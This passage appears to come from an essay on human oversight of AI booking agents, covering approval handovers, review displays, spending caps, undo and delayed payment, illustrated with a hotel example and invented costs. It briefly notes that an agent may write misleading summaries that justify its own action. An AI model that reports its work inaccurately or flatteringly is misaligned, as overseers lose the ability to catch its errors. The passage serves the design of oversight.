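Later work does not show that human review is a dependable safeguard. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Results varied by task, and combinations tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. It therefore makes sense to ask guests whether they want breakfast, which they know better than any agent, but software is probably better at comparing every final price with a limit.

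A booking app could use cognitive forcing sparingly, such as for expensive trips. Before it displays the trip, it might ask the guest to name the two conditions that matter most, then compare them with the booking. A guest who writes "breakfast" would reveal the mistake if the agent had left breakfast out. If an app asked the same question before every order of printer paper, people would soon click through it.

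### A better handover for the hotel booking

When an agent returns a decision to a person, that person needs to know the exact action, the doubtful fact, the alternatives and what would change the choice, and needs enough time to decide. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly recommend that the agent block the next action, name what is missing and offer a specific way forward, such as a question, one further check or a handoff to a person. If the agent needs approval, they say it should also describe the consequences.

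Suppose the agent has noticed the $440 total and found a second hotel. A good message to the guest might contain the following.

| Part of the handover | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay Hotel A $440 for two nights, with no refund |
| Doubtful fact | The platform listed $380, but checkout adds $60 in fees, which exceeds the $400 limit |
| Alternatives | Hotel B costs $380 in total, including breakfast |
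| What would change the choice | Hotel A makes sense only if the guest prefers it enough to pay $60 more and buy breakfast separately |
| Time to decide | Hotel B will hold its room until 6 p.m., and the agent will not pay without an answer |

A message that reads "Confirm your booking at Hotel A?" omits most of this, though it may get an answer faster.

The choice of buttons also matters. Pochampally answered every question from the agents with the same approval. The agents carried out the action 97.5% of the time when the question was a simple request for permission, 65.0% when it offered an alternative, and 33.3% when it concerned timing. If an agent asks "Should I book Hotel A, or would you prefer Hotel B?", "Yes" is ambiguous, so the guest should get one button for each hotel and another to change the request.

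Some systems already distinguish approving an action from taking back control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can let the user either confirm a proposed action or take over before execution to change its details or add information. A guest who needs breakfast requires the second option, because approving or rejecting Hotel A would not correct the agent's list of requirements.

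The table works for the overcharge because the agent knows about it, but the agent would not report the breakfast problem because it sees nothing doubtful there. Every approval screen should therefore display the guest's original words next to the booking terms, here "breakfast included" next to "breakfast not included". Software should copy both directly from the guest's message and the hotel's page. If the agent writes a summary instead, it may repeat its own mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that took an action may also produce the explanation and the confidence statement that justify it.

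Catching the misreading before the search would be even better. The agent could show its list of conditions, with the price limit marked as required and breakfast as optional, and let the guest correct it. Claude Code users' willingness to reject plans suggests that people pay more attention at this stage, although they may reject a plan for reasons other than an error. But Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later action. For example, a guest who approves "find a hotel under $400" has not seen the $440 charge.

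People who check an agent's work can still miss its errors, and how many they find may depend on how the work is displayed. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 more people to try several displays that summarized the agent's work. Participants found the most errors when the display compared the result with the task's requirements, and the fewest when it showed a flowchart of the process. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

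The researchers then built a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 participants. It helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on overall accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface. Comparing the request with the booking may give a hurried guest the same false confidence, particularly if the display lists eight matches and one mismatch in the same color. Displaying only the mismatches might help, but a small study of question-answering tasks cannot show whether it would work for purchases.

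### Spending caps, undo and delayed payment

Besides asking the guest, other safeguards can limit the damage from a bad booking. A spending cap makes the payment service refuse any charge above a set amount. Undo lets the guest reverse a booking the agent has made, for example through free cancellation. Delayed payment reserves the room first and charges the card later, so the guest has time to object.

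An example with invented costs shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 17 of 100 bookings are wrong: 10 overcharge the guest by $60, and 7 lack a $30 breakfast. Suppose also that asking costs the guest $3 in time and attention, and that a cap stops every overcharge, after which the agent finds an equally good room at the right price.

| Control | Cost of the control | Remaining losses | Total per 100 bookings |
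|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $810 | $810 |
| Ask every time, guest catches half of the errors | $300 | $405 | $705 |
| Ask every time, guest catches 13.6% | $300 | $700 | $1,000 |
| Spending cap | $0 | $210 | $210 |
| Spending cap, and ask every time (half caught) | $300 | $105 | $405 |
| Free cancellation for $5 more per room, half of the errors noticed in time | $500 | $405 | $905 |
| Spending cap, and free cancellation at no extra price (half noticed) | $0 | $105 | $105 |

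The cap works well here because most of the losses come from an error that software can recognize. If all 17 errors were missing breakfasts, the cap would save nothing. Once the cap is in place, asking about every booking costs $300 of attention and prevents only $105 of losses. Asking about a few doubtful bookings could still be worthwhile.

A guest might gladly pay $405 for a perfect room, so a charge slightly above the cap is a good reason to ask the guest. A cap on each payment does not stop an agent from making the same $380 booking three times, so the payment service also needs a limit for the whole trip.

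Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, combine several of these controls in an example about business travel. An agent has to rebook a flight after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 more. Within those limits it can hold a fare and draft a message, but it cannot buy the ticket without approval. Outside them, it must ask a person, and if nobody approves the change, it releases the hold. Armesto and Kolb do not test this conceptual proposal.

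A hold gives the guest some of the benefits of undo without the trouble of getting a refund, because no money has moved yet. But few hotels will hold a cheap room for long without payment, and the price may rise while the guest decides. Free cancellation is easier to find, but refundable rooms often cost more, and the guest still has to notice the error before the deadline, which is the same human check at a later time. Zhu and Cai distinguish control from notification, and an agent that books a nonrefundable room before asking whether the guest likes it gives the guest only notification.

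*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible steps, such as drafts, trial runs and staged changes, whenever the task permits. For example, a booking agent could choose a room's refundable rate when it costs the same as the non-refundable one. The guest would not have to answer any questions, and a missed breakfast would be easier to correct.

With these controls, someone still has to set the spending limit before the agent starts and check the booking before the cancellation deadline. A travel company can set the limit for all its customers and remind them to check their bookings. It also has to decide what happens if a guest does not reply. Canceling protects the guest's money but could leave them without a room, so it is a reasonable default in a city with plenty of vacancies but a bad one during a festival.
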